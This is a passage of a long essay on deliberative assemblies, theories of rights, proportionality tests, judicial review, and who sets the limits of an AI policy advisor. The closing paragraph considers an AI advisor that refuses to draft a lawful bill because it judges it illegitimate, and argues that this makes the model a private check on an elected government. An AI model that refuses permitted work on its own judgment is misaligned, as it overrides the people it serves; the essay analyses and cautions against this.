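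Some participants may also have more influence than others. The political theorist Lynn Sanders warned in 1997 that people with higher status talk more in discussions and that others take them more seriously, whatever the quality of their arguments. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker later had 94 five-person groups decide how to redistribute income. Women spoke much less than their share of the time when they were outnumbered and the group decided by majority rule.

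In 2022 Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues looked for signs that men or richer and better-educated people had dominated the discussions in 21 Deliberative Polls. If they had, groups should have moved towards the opinions those members held at the start. The researchers found no consistent pattern of this kind. But their method can't detect arguments that nobody made. If a cleaner keeps quiet about how a policy would affect her shifts, nobody's opinion moves, and the data look the same as if she had nothing to say.

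### Who turns up and who sets the agenda

In Korea, about 70% of the people surveyed didn't volunteer to deliberate, and the committee couldn't correct for unmeasured differences between them and the volunteers, such as trust in engineers.

The volunteers may be less unusual than this suggests. A 2010 study by Michael Neblo and colleagues found that the Americans most willing to deliberate included many who were fed up with ordinary party politics, and that young people and people on low incomes were more interested than their usual political activity would suggest. But expressing interest in a survey is easier than attending for a weekend, which can mean finding childcare, and the Dallas participants were still better educated than the control group.

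Organisers have more control over the agenda than over attendance. Fishkin's team asked liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals for a later Deliberative Poll on reforming American democracy, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate, Please?* Including both camps guards against party bias, but the list could still omit ideas that political scientists in general dislike.

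Letting the opposing sides write their own briefing chapters, as in Korea, protects participants from a slanted summary. It works best when a dispute has two well-organised sides. Disabled people who stand to lose a benefit may disagree among themselves about what to ask for, and some belong to no organisation that could write their chapter. Participants can't be relied on to notice what is missing. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. That is reassuring about the moderators, but it is weak evidence about whether the choice of proposals influenced participants. Repeating a panel with a different briefing would be a better test.

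### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that good laws made on people's behalf aren't enough for self-rule. In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), she objects to giving even perfectly run mini-publics the power to decide, because everyone else would have to defer to them without being able to judge whether they were right.

Lafont points out that when a panel is divided, we can't conclude that we would have sided with the majority just because the participants are people like us. Suppose a Korean opponent of the reactors learns that 59.5% of the panel voted to finish them. The other 40.5% were also citizens like her and heard the same arguments. Unless she knows which participants shared her values, she can't tell which side she would have joined. She also can't vote the panel out, as she could a government, because it broke up after its last session.

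Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren defended a more limited kind of trust in 2012. People don't have time to study most policies, so they already rely on parties, newspapers and campaign groups. A panel whose members had nothing to gain and heard both sides may deserve more trust than any of these, and someone who has checked that a panel meets these conditions isn't deferring blindly. Landemore adds that elected parliaments also pass laws that most citizens have never thought about.

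These answers seem good enough for a decision about power stations, where most people on the losing side give up little. They are weaker when a policy takes something important from a few people, because a claimant who loses her income needs a better justification than the good character of the people who recommended it. Lafont would still let citizens use mini-publics to challenge existing laws and force neglected issues onto the agenda, so that a panel's conclusion starts a public argument instead of ending it. An advisor that followed her advice would report the minority's reasons as carefully as the majority's.

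### Assemblies and public votes

Another way to avoid blind deference is to hold a referendum on what an assembly recommends. But the best-known cases show why the result is a poor test of the assembly's judgment.

In 2004 British Columbia asked an assembly of 160 citizens to spend most of a year studying how the province elected its legislature. They voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, a system in which people rank candidates in districts with several seats. In a referendum in May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the change, but it failed because the government had required 60%. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39.1% supported it. If referendums tested the assembly's judgment, the same reasoning would have done fairly well in 2005 and badly in 2009.

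Surveys in 2005 found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, partly because they saw its members as ordinary people. This fits MacKenzie and Warren's account of trust, although people who followed the assembly may already have been keener on reform.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly may have had its main effect on politicians rather than on voters in the 2018 abortion referendum. In the assembly, 64% of members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and 66.4% of voters later agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The similar percentages make this look like a success for deliberation, but the two votes were on different questions, since the referendum only gave parliament the power to legislate. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters also said they had always known how they would vote. Politicians,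 however, had avoided the subject for years, and the assembly gave them some evidence that the public would accept a more liberal law.

On 8 March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that had grown out of a later assembly on gender equality. About 68% voted against widening the constitution's definition of the family, and about 74% against replacing a clause on women's duties in the home with one on care. However, voters were not offered the assembly's own proposal on care, which would have obliged the state to take reasonable measures to support care both at home and in the wider community. The government's text said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families, and some disability campaigners opposed it for that reason.

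The proposals from France's climate convention never went to a public vote. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 citizens drew up 149 proposals for cutting emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send them "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. He immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament weakened many others, and the government abandoned a planned referendum on putting climate protection in the constitution. In early 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Anyone could see whether Moon kept his pledge, because it covered a single choice, but with 149 proposals Macron could claim to have accepted nearly all of them while the members felt ignored.

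If deliberation changes minds, assemblies and referendums should sometimes disagree. When voters reject an assembly's recommendation, the result doesn't show which of them judged better. Agreement doesn't show that deliberation improved judgment either, because an assembly would also match the public if deliberation had changed nobody's mind.

A more informative test is to give some voters the assembly's reasons and see what they do. Researchers did this in Oregon in 2010, when a panel of 24 citizens studied a ballot measure on mandatory prison sentences and opposed it by 21 to 3. In an online experiment, voters who read the panel's one-page statement were much less likely to support the measure than voters who hadn't. The measure still passed with 57% of the vote. The experiment suggests that the panel's conclusion was closer to informed opinion than the referendum result was, at least if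 the statement was fair.

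## The case for putting rights first

Deliberation may improve a majority's judgment, but it doesn't limit what the majority can do to everyone else. An assembly could hear all the evidence about a Traveller site, vote 85 to 15 to close it, and leave ten people without homes. Defenders of rights think losses like these need a better justification than majority support, however well informed the majority is. An advisor that took this view would check what a policy does to individuals before considering its popularity.

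### How strict a right is

Most policies help some people at the expense of others, and governments usually defend them by pointing to the overall gain. Ronald Dworkin thought some interests were too important to sacrifice for an overall gain. Möller (2017), in *Dworkin's Theory of Rights in the Age of Proportionality*, quotes his description of a political right as "a trump over the kind of trade-off argument that normally justifies political action". Möller's example is a government that wants to close a communist newspaper to reduce strikes, which would make the economy richer and hospitals better. Even if the government is right about the economy, the publisher's right to press freedom defeats the argument.

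Dworkin called rights "trumps", but he accepted that a government could override a right to protect other people's rights or to prevent a catastrophe. Waldron (2000), in *Pildes on Dworkin's theory of rights*, reads the metaphor as a limit on the kinds of reason a state may use. On this reading, a council can't close the Traveller site on the grounds that the neighbours dislike Travellers, but it might be able to close it because the land floods.

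Hostile neighbours can still disguise their hostility as concern about traffic. Möller suggests testing whether the stated reason justifies the policy, rather than guessing at motives. Germany once defended its ban on incest partly by saying it prevented genetic damage to children, although it lets other couples with a high genetic risk have children. An advisor could similarly check whether the council has closed other sites that cause as much traffic.

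Robert Nozick set a stricter limit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints, which rule out certain actions whatever their goal, even if it is to protect rights. Suppose a sheriff could frame one innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill five people. Someone who wanted as few rights violations as possible would frame him, but a side constraint forbids it. Nozick argued that there are only separate people, with no larger social being to enjoy the net gain, so the sheriff would be using one person for the benefit of others. *Towards a More Particularist View of Rights' Stringency* (Rumbold, 2018) points out that even Nozick seems to have allowed an exception to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

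The rights Nozick recognised matter as much as how strictly he applied them. He thought property rights were so strong that he compared taxing earnings to forced labour. An advisor that adopted his whole theory would reject almost any disability benefit before considering who should qualify.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave priority to a shorter list of basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, freedom of speech, the vote and protection from arbitrary arrest. He left out the freedom to own factories or to make any contract one likes. He argued that once a society is rich enough for people to use the basic liberties, it may restrict them only to protect those liberties. Even a large rise in the incomes of the poor wouldn't justify taking away their votes. But no single liberty is absolute, so a government could limit spending on election campaigns if this made political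 liberty more equal.

### Why self-interested people would want rights

People who reject all three theories may still want rights for selfish reasons. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person choosing a society's voting rules before knowing which votes she will win. She wants to keep two kinds of cost low.

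External costs are the costs that other people's decisions impose on a person. Suppose anyone in a town can have their own street repaired and charge it to all the taxpayers. Each resident gets most of the benefit of repairing their own street but pays only a small part of the bill, so people order too many repairs and she has to help pay for them all. If more people have to agree to each repair, she can expect fewer decisions that harm her. Under unanimity she can veto any decision, so her external costs fall to zero.

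Decision costs are the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement. They rise slowly at first as more people have to agree, because a group that needs only some of the residents can replace anyone who asks for too much. They rise steeply close to unanimity, when everyone's consent is needed and each person can hold out for a better deal. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, points out that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision costs were all that mattered.

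The best rule for her is the one with the smallest total loss. Suppose she expects the following losses, in arbitrary units, from two kinds of decision.

| Share who must agree | Decision costs | External costs, street repairs | Total, street repairs | External costs, taking homes | Total, taking homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 25 | 27 | 200 | 202 |
| 51% | 5 | 10 | **15** | 150 | 155 |
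| 75% | 12 | 5 | 17 | 90 | 102 |
| 90% | 25 | 2 | 27 | 40 | **65** |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A rational person choosing among these voting rules will pick a simple majority for street repairs and 90% for taking people's homes. Buchanan and Tullock found that majority rule is best only if it happens to have the lowest costs. They expected a rational person to demand near unanimity for decisions that restrict established human or property rights, because those decisions could harm her the most.

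Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends on a person not knowing which side of future decisions she will be on. They compare her to someone agreeing on the rules of a game before play begins. They concede that their analysis has little relevance to a society divided into lasting racial, religious or class coalitions, one of which has the upper hand. A member of a secure majority who knows that the council will never take her own home has no selfish reason to make it harder for the council to take a Traveller's home. Rawls avoided this problem by asking what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their race, class or religion. But the veil is a moral requirement to be impartial, and someone who cares only about her own interests has no reason to accept it.

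The model also starts from existing rights, so high thresholds protect whoever benefits from current arrangements. If a disability benefit counts as an established right, the government needs near-unanimity to cut it. If property counts as a right but the benefit doesn't, the government needs near-unanimity to raise the taxes that pay for the benefit.

An advisor could still use the main idea and look for broader support the more a policy could harm any one person. This would be a sensible precaution when the losers are a sizeable minority. It wouldn't protect very small groups such as Gypsies and Irish Travellers, who need a veto or a right because a policy could pass a 90% threshold without any of their votes.

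### A constraint or a penalty

A developer could build rights into an advisor in two ways. In the constraint design, the advisor discards every policy that violates a right and recommends the most popular of those that remain. In the penalty design, it keeps all the policies but lowers the score of any that violate rights:

Score(x) = S(x) − λ · V(x)

Here S(x) is support for policy x, V(x) is the number of rights it violates, and λ is the penalty for each violation. Suppose 85% of residents support closing the Traveller site, 60% support moving it to a place the Travellers have agreed to, and 40% support leaving it alone. Closing the site violates one right and the other options violate none. Under the constraint design, the advisor recommends moving the site. With a penalty of 20 points, closing the site scores 65, which beats the 60 for moving it. With a penalty of 30, closing it scores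 only 55. Closing the site scores highest whenever its lead in support over moving it, here 25 points, is greater than the penalty.

The developer can replace a constraint with a large penalty only if the benefits weighed against it have an upper limit. Percentages have one. No lead can exceed 100 points, so a penalty of 101 has the same effect as a constraint whenever at least one option violates no right. But if the advisor adds up benefits across people, the total has no limit, and enough people with small gains can outweigh any penalty. A penalty of 1,000 units might protect the Travellers in a village, but it would not protect them in a city where 1,001 neighbours would each gain one unit from the closure.

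Brink (2024) observes in *Two Conceptions of Rights* that people think about rights in both ways without always noticing the difference. Rumbold describes a similar contrast between rights that outweigh other reasons and rights that exclude them. He illustrates exclusion with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone promises their partner to plan the weekend around their own wishes. To keep the promise, they must leave the partner's wishes out of the decision, however strong those wishes are.

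The penalty design also handles the sheriff case badly. If the advisor counts every violation that follows from a decision, it will recommend framing the innocent man to save five others. Counting only violations that the government itself commits would avoid this and make the design more like Nozick's theory, but enough public support could still outweigh the penalty.

Constraints have their own problems. If every policy violates some right, the advisor has nothing to recommend, whereas with penalties it could still pick the least bad one. Many violations are also uncertain. An advisor that discarded every policy with a 1% chance of leading to a wrongful arrest would have to discard most policing, so it needs a threshold, and someone has to choose it. Finally, strict constraints ignore how serious a violation is, so an unnecessary question on a benefits form would rule out a policy just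 as torture would.

The European Convention on Human Rights combines the two approaches. It prohibits torture without exception, but allows governments to interfere with private life when necessary for purposes such as public safety or the country's economic well-being. An advisor could likewise apply constraints to a short list of the worst violations and some form of weighing to everything else.

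### The proportionality test

Courts do this weighing with the proportionality test. A court first establishes that a policy interferes with a right, which is usually easy because courts define rights broadly. Möller describes the four steps that follow, which the proposed ban on social media for under-16s can illustrate.

1. **Legitimate aim.** Protecting children's health is a legitimate aim. On Möller's account, stopping teenagers from living in a way that the majority considers worthless isn't.
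2. **Suitability.** The ban must do at least something to achieve its aim. It would fail if practically every 14-year-old could get around the age checks.
3. **Necessity.** The ban fails if a less restrictive policy would work equally well. A law against addictive features would restrict teenagers less, so the question is whether it would protect them as effectively.
4. **Balancing.** The harm to the people whose rights the ban restricts must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

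An advisor could be especially useful at the third step, since it can search for alternatives that a department hasn't considered. But most cases turn on the fourth. Jürgen Habermas complained that there are no rational standards for this kind of weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy answered him with a formula. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, gives it as:

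Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ · Wᵢ · Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ · Wⱼ · Rⱼ)

The top line describes the right and the bottom line describes the competing aim. I is how serious the harm to each would be if the other prevailed, which Alexy scores as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. W is the abstract importance of each, so life, for example, can count for more than a general freedom to do as one likes. R is how reliable the evidence is, scored as 1 for reliable, ½ for plausible and ¼ for not evidently false. The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the competing aim prevails if it is below 1. A result of 1 is a tie, which leaves the legislature free to choose.

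Suppose an advisor judges that the social media ban would seriously restrict teenagers' freedom of expression (4), and that this is certain (1). It expects a moderate benefit to children's health (2), but the evidence is only plausible (½). If the two principles are equally important in the abstract, their weights cancel out:

(4 × 1) / (2 × ½) = 4

Freedom of expression prevails, so the advisor rejects the ban. If new research reliably showed a serious benefit, the result would be (4 × 1) / (4 × 1) = 1, and parliament could decide either way.

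When the abstract weights are equal, no benefit can outweigh a serious and certain interference, because the denominator in Alexy's formula can't exceed 4. The formula therefore gives rights more protection than a penalty that enough beneficiaries could outweigh. The number of people who benefit matters only if it changes someone's judgment about how serious the loss would be without the policy.

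The scores come from legal argument. Alexy illustrates this with a case about the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic army reservist a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered that order a serious interference with free expression. It thought the first insult did moderate harm at most, since the magazine had been giving silly birth names to many public figures, so the award for that insult was disproportionate. But it considered "cripple" a serious humiliation and let the award for it stand. On Alexy's scale, free expression outweighs the harm by 4 to 2 in the first dispute and equals it at 4 to 4 in the second.

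The formula can also help identify what a court must have assumed. When the same court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis, it found only plausible evidence that the ban was necessary. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the public health side of the formula was at most 4 × ½ = 2. The court must therefore have considered the loss of liberty no more than moderate.

The legal scholar Riehm objects that Alexy's scale isn't transparent, and Alexy accepts that the numbers only illustrate judgments people have already made. The formula is therefore better suited to explaining an advisor's conclusion than to reaching it. A minister who sees "4, because the evidence of benefit is weak" knows which assumption to challenge. If she thinks the teenagers' loss is only moderate and the evidence is reliable, the result becomes (2 × 1) / (2 × 1) = 1.

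### The Dutch fraud detector

In February 2020, The Hague District Court applied these ideas to SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The government used it to link tax, benefits, housing and other records from different public bodies and to identify people worth investigating. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and according to the court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), it was hard to think of any personal data that the law left out. Several civil society groups had sued, arguing that the law violated the right to private life.

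The court sided with the government on most points. Nobody disputed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The state put welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the court agreed that there was a pressing need to act. The claimants said that SyRI had produced no results and that the public had a negative or at least reserved attitude towards it, but neither point persuaded the court. It considered SyRI a suitable tool and didn't require proof in advance that it worked. The claimants also proposed stricter checks when people first apply for benefits, but they hadn't shown that these would make SyRI unnecessary.

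The law failed at the balancing stage because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. The government kept secret the risk model and the indicators that made someone look suspicious, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, and a report could stay on the register for two years. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The judges couldn't tell whether the safeguards prevented this, though they didn't find that it had happened. No independent body reviewed each project beforehand, so the agencies that wanted the data decided for themselves whether they needed it.

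The court ruled that the parts of the law on SyRI had no binding effect. It didn't forbid risk profiles in general or order the government to give the claimants its model.

An advisor that only compared the money saved with the privacy lost could easily have approved SyRI, since the court accepted that the fraud was serious and the tool suitable. Alexy's formula has no obvious place for the flaw that decided the case. An advisor could give the claimed benefits a low score for reliability, but that wouldn't account for the unfairness to a person who can't contest a report she has never heard about. The advisor should therefore also ask who can inspect a system, who reviews it and how people can appeal.

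It would help to ask these questions while officials are still drafting the law. The Dutch government had launched five SyRI projects under the law before the court stopped it. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) similarly argues that in Britain a ruling against one AI system can't fix problems that many systems share.

### When everyone prefers less freedom

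Rights can conflict even with unanimous preferences. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the idea that some choices belong to one person alone, such as whether to sleep on your back or your belly. His best-known example has two people, usually called Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their preferences:

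- Lewd most wants Prude to read it, then to read it himself, then for nobody to read it.
- Prude most wants nobody to read it, then to read it himself, then for Lewd to read it.

If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, the decision is Lewd's, and he would rather read it. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, the decision is Prude's, and he would rather nobody did. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. The ranking is therefore circular, because Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than Prude reading it.

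Sen proved that if people may have any preferences, no method of social choice can always follow unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over one private choice each. Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities assumes too that society should follow unanimous preferences, so an advisor that maximises a sum of utilities can't guarantee everyone the final say over some private choices.

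Lewd and Prude may not be able to solve the problem with a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd agrees not to, even though both would prefer this to leaving each other free. Someone would have to check that Prude was really reading, and Sen thought it illiberal to enforce a contract like that.

Nozick's simpler answer was that rights give some decisions to individuals instead of ranking outcomes, and society chooses only among the options that remain. Lewd chooses to read the book, Prude chooses not to, and society has nothing left to decide. This is the constraint design again, and its drawback is that both would have preferred Prude to read the book instead of Lewd. The same problem could arise in politics. Two religious communities might each care more about restricting the other's schools than about running their own. Both would then prefer a law restricting all the schools to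 one that left them free, and an advisor that put rights first would have to recommend against the law both communities prefer.

### Conflict, cost and vagueness

Critics also point out that rights can conflict. Children have a right to express themselves and a right to protection from harm, and a social media law may have to limit one to protect the other. Nozick's side constraints mostly avoid this because they only forbid actions, so a government can respect them all by doing nothing. Conflicts are much harder to avoid once people also have rights to protection or to an income.

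Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls specificationists, deny that such conflicts are real. They think every right has built-in exceptions that a full statement of it would include. The right to protest, for example, would be a right to protest unless doing so seriously endangers life, spreads a deadly disease, and so on. Joel Feinberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that nobody could list all the exceptions, and that people can't use a right defined this way to settle a dispute because they have to settle the dispute before they can define the right.

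It also can't explain why someone whose right is overridden is still owed something. If a starving man eats the pie on your windowsill, he may have been entitled to it, but he should still apologise and pay for it if he can. Thomson concluded that rights do conflict, and that an overridden right leaves obligations behind. So when an advisor recommends a policy that overrides someone's right, it should also say what the government owes that person.

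Critics also complain that rights stop governments from doing useful things. While a court waits for better evidence about a social media ban, some children may come to harm. Alexy's formula at least counts this harm, because its denominator measures what would happen if the government did nothing. Failing a proportionality test also rarely rules out a policy's aim. The Dutch government could still fight fraud, even with risk profiles, if it added proper safeguards. In an extreme case, such as killing one person to save a billion, few people would insist on that person's right.

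These replies reduce the drawbacks of putting rights first but don't remove them. Safeguards are expensive, and some frauds will succeed because of them. Rumbold questions whether every right must be hard to override just because it is a right, and suggests judging separately how strict each one is. That seems sensible for an advisor, which would otherwise give a trivial privacy complaint the same force as a claim of torture.

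Vagueness is the most serious of the three objections. The phrase "private life" can cover more than it seems to. Residents near Heathrow Airport relied on it at the European Court of Human Rights to challenge night flights that disturbed their sleep. Möller discusses the legal theorist George Letsas's warning that human rights will lose their special force if they grow to cover everything that justice covers. Möller replies that courts only check that the burden on each person is reasonable, not that the policy is the fairest possible. But a vague standard can also protect people too little. In 2014 the same court upheld France's ban on full-face veils, partly because it accepted "living together" as a legitimate aim, and a majority could invoke that aim against many things it dislikes.

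Courts make vague rights more precise by deciding cases. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares this to training AI models to follow broad principles, since judges and models both have to extend what they have learned from past examples to new situations. Precedents would give an advisor a good basis for flagging another system like SyRI. They would help less with the social media ban, where reasonable people could rate teenagers' loss a 2 or a 4 and reach different verdicts. Choosing between those numbers would be a political judgment for a language model or a judge, which is why Waldron objects to letting courts overrule legislatures on what rights require.

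## Who decides what rights require

People who care equally about rights can disagree about whether a social media ban harms teenagers' freedom moderately or seriously, so somebody has to settle the question. In the United States and many other democracies, judges have the final say. Critics think elected legislatures should have it. With an AI policy advisor, the company that built the model may have a say too.

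### Waldron's case for legislatures

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, makes the best-known argument against the judges. His target is strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a law that violates rights, so that it becomes a dead letter. The argument assumes a society that meets four conditions:

- Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, and all adults can vote for the legislature.
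- It has independent courts that also work reasonably well.
- Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
- They still disagree, in good faith, about what those rights require.

In such a society, Waldron sees no reason to expect better answers from courts. Judges spend much of their effort on precedents and the wording of a constitution, which distracts them from the moral question. In the 1960s, British MPs debated abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty seriously and reached liberal conclusions without a court forcing them to. American courts, by contrast, struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935.

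Waldron also thinks judicial review is unfair. Judges disagree about rights just as citizens do, and like members of parliament, they settle their disagreements by majority vote. But in a 5–4 ruling, the only people who vote are nine unelected judges.

Waldron answers the usual objection, that majorities will tyrannise minorities, by arguing that people who lose a vote about rights haven't necessarily lost any rights, since they may have been wrong about what rights they have. He does worry about cases where the winners of the vote are also the people who benefit, and the losers are the people whose rights are at stake. The vote to close a Traveller site fits this description. If the neighbours are also prejudiced, the third condition fails and his argument may fail too.

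The social media ban is less clear. The under-16s whose freedom is at stake can't vote for the legislature. But every voter was once 14 and many have children, so there is less reason to suspect indifference or hostility.

### What courts can add

John Hart Ely, an American constitutional scholar, defended a narrower role for judges in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He agreed that judges shouldn't impose their own values on the public, and wanted them to act like referees, who step in when a team breaks the rules but not when the wrong team scores. He thought courts should intervene when the people in power make it harder to vote them out, for example by restricting speech or the vote, and when a majority keeps disadvantaging a minority out of prejudice, because such a minority can't protect itself by forming alliances as other groups do.

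Much of Waldron's argument doesn't apply to Ely's first category, because a legislature can't claim the authority of a fair vote for a law that makes votes unfair. Waldron himself calls the way American states draw electoral districts disgraceful, but points out that courts have hardly dared to intervene. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts can't hear complaints about districts drawn to favour a party.

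The second category is harder to apply without deciding what rights people have. Burglars are also an unpopular minority, and laws against burglary disadvantage them. To explain why a court should protect Travellers but not burglars, a judge needs some view about which interests matter, and people disagree about that in the way Waldron describes.

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, defends judicial review without assuming that judges are wiser than legislators. He thinks that failing to protect a right is usually worse than protecting it too much, so it makes sense to give two institutions the chance to block a bad law. If a legislature passes 20% of the proposals that violate rights, and a court independently misses 20% of those, only 4% of the violations survive. But a second check also blocks more of the harmless laws. If each institution wrongly blocks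 10% of them, the share blocked rises from 10% to 19%.

The benefit shrinks if judges and legislators share the same prejudices, since they will then miss the same violations. Fallon's argument is also weak when both sides have rights. The judges who struck down labour laws protected employers' freedom of contract too much and workers too little.

An advisor could supply a similar second check, and its mistakes would do less harm. If it only warns officials that a policy may violate a right, a false alarm wastes an afternoon of their time but doesn't block a law.

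### Sharing the last word

Some countries let courts rule on rights without making their rulings final. Under section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the notwithstanding clause, a legislature can declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, so an election always comes before renewal. The clause doesn't apply to the right to vote, an exception consistent with Ely's view.

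In 2019 Quebec used Canada's notwithstanding clause, which lets legislatures override some Charter rights, to protect a law that bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. It invoked the clause before any court had ruled on the law, and renewed its use in 2024. Ontario used the clause in 2022 to ban a strike by education workers, but after a public outcry it repealed the law within two weeks. Voters therefore act as a check on the clause only if enough of them object, and the Quebec law mainly affects religious minorities.

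In Britain, the Human Rights Act 1998 lets senior courts declare that an act of Parliament is incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the incompatible act stays in force until Parliament changes it. In 2004 the highest court made such a declaration about the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, and Parliament replaced the policy within months. But after a Scottish court made one about the ban on prisoners voting, MPs voted 234 to 22 in 2011 to keep the ban, which remains largely in place.

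Waldron objects to strong judicial review, and he treats the British system as a weak form of judicial review. He still doubts that any wording can make the exchange between courts and legislatures equal, because courts' public declarations of what rights mean always put a legislature at some disadvantage. For example, an elected majority that disagrees with a court about free speech will look as if it opposes free speech.

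In Britain, a minister who introduces a bill must also either state that it is compatible with the Convention or say that they cannot and ask Parliament to proceed anyway. This suits an advisor well, because it could draft the reasons for and against such a statement and leave the decision to people whom voters can remove. The advisor would have to be stricter about regulations, since British courts can usually quash a regulation that violates Convention rights.

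### Who sets an advisor's limits

An advisor's working limits can come from several places at once, and they differ in who can change them and who can object.

| Source of the limit | Who can change it | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | A higher court, or a legislature where the constitution allows | People with legal standing who can afford a case |
| Statute | The legislature | Voters and, in many countries, litigants |
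| Executive order or purchasing rule | The president or minister | Contractors and legislators, and sometimes the people affected |
| Developer's value document or terms of use | The developer | Large customers, by negotiating; everyone else, by complaining |
| Public process | Whoever has authority over the final text | Participants, while the process is open |

Waldron's argument supports only the second row. He defends laws that elected legislatures have debated and passed, and he accepts that courts may require officials to stay within the law. A department can't use his argument to justify an internal rule about what its advisor may mention, and a software company has an even weaker claim. Judges at least hear both sides, publish their reasons and face appeals.

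### The American neutrality order

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, is the clearest example of an executive setting limits. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that it should be nonpartisan, and that developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

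In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. They must write the principles into their contracts and obtain basic documentation about each model, including its rules on acceptable use. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance relies mainly on disclosure and doesn't set a bias score above which agencies can't buy a model.

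The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Americans are divided on this, so the order's definition of neutrality favors one side. A future president could replace it with the opposite definition on the first day in office, much as Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. People who get a worse policy because of either definition probably won't find out.

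How a model appears to lean politically depends on what the test measures. Frazier and Reddie cite a 2026 Washington Post test in which only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, among leading models, answered policy questions neutrally at least half the time. ChatGPT-5.5 gave left-leaning answers in the vast majority of cases. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all since released newer models.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a different kind of test in November 2025. It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and checked whether they put equal effort into both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, with Google's and xAI's models slightly ahead of both. A company that designs a test may also train its models for it, which could explain why this result differs from the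 earlier one. Another, simpler explanation is that a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean left when someone asks which policy is better.

Neither test measures whether a model judges rights correctly. If one party wants to close Traveller sites and the other doesn't, an advisor that correctly warns that the closures would violate the right to a home will favour the second party every time, and a test of political lean will give it a worse score for this. The tests are useful for detecting a slant on questions of taste or priority, but an agency that selects models on them alone could end up with an advisor that avoids giving unwelcome legal advice.

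### What developers write down

Developers set their own limits on a model before any government buys it. Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Frazier and Reddie note that Anthropic describes the character of a good and wise agent, while OpenAI gives more explicit directions and a hierarchy of instructions.

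Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 and OpenAI's Model Spec of late 2025 mostly agree on political neutrality. Both companies want their models to be accurate, to present several perspectives where people reasonably disagree, and to avoid pushing an agenda. Anthropic compares Claude to professionals who deal with the public and usually keep their political opinions to themselves.

OpenAI requires its models to comply with applicable laws, while Anthropic lists the rule of law among many values for Claude to weigh. Anthropic adds that Claude can support checks and balances even where the law doesn't require them, because existing laws may not anticipate what AI makes possible.

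Anthropic forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, it asks Claude to judge legitimacy by whether people gained power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. It also tells Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate power grab even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI instead makes commitments about how its models are used, including that nobody should use them for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

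Suppose a minister asks an AI advisor to draft a lawful bill that would postpone local elections for three years. Anthropic's text gives the model a reason to question the bill even though it is lawful, and OpenAI's commitment on civic participation might too. But a model that refuses lawful work as illegitimate acts as a private check on an elected government, using a standard that neither voters nor judges chose. A model that raises the objection and then drafts the bill would warn the minister and leave the decision to Parliament.

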